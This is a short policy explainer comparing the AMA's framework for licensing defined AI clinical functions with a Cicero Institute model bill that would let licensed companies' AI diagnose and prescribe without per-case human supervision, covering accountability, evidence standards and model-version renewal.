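- The AMA's October framework would authorise an AI system to perform a defined clinical function, with authority that it must earn "through evidence" and keep by performing well. The AMA would hold developers responsible for the design, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.
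- A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would license a company as a health care provider, whose AI could diagnose and prescribe with no human supervision of each case. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions, which did not pass.

The difference is partly about who is accountable. Under the bill, the company could be fined or lose its licence, but the physician it names as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's output. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, published in November, sets out a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. That policy is compatible with the October framework, which licenses a function rather than a practitioner.

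The bill also sets a lower standard of evidence than the *JAMA* argument might suggest. To get a full licence, an AI service would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", so it would not need to outperform a doctor who uses AI. That standard might be acceptable where the alternative is no doctor at all. But if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, before any regulator had confirmed the service's performance.

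A licence for software would also need renewing more often than a doctor's, because a company can replace its model in a day. Each new version might be better on average but worse for some patients, so a regulator would have to test each one on the kinds of people it treats.
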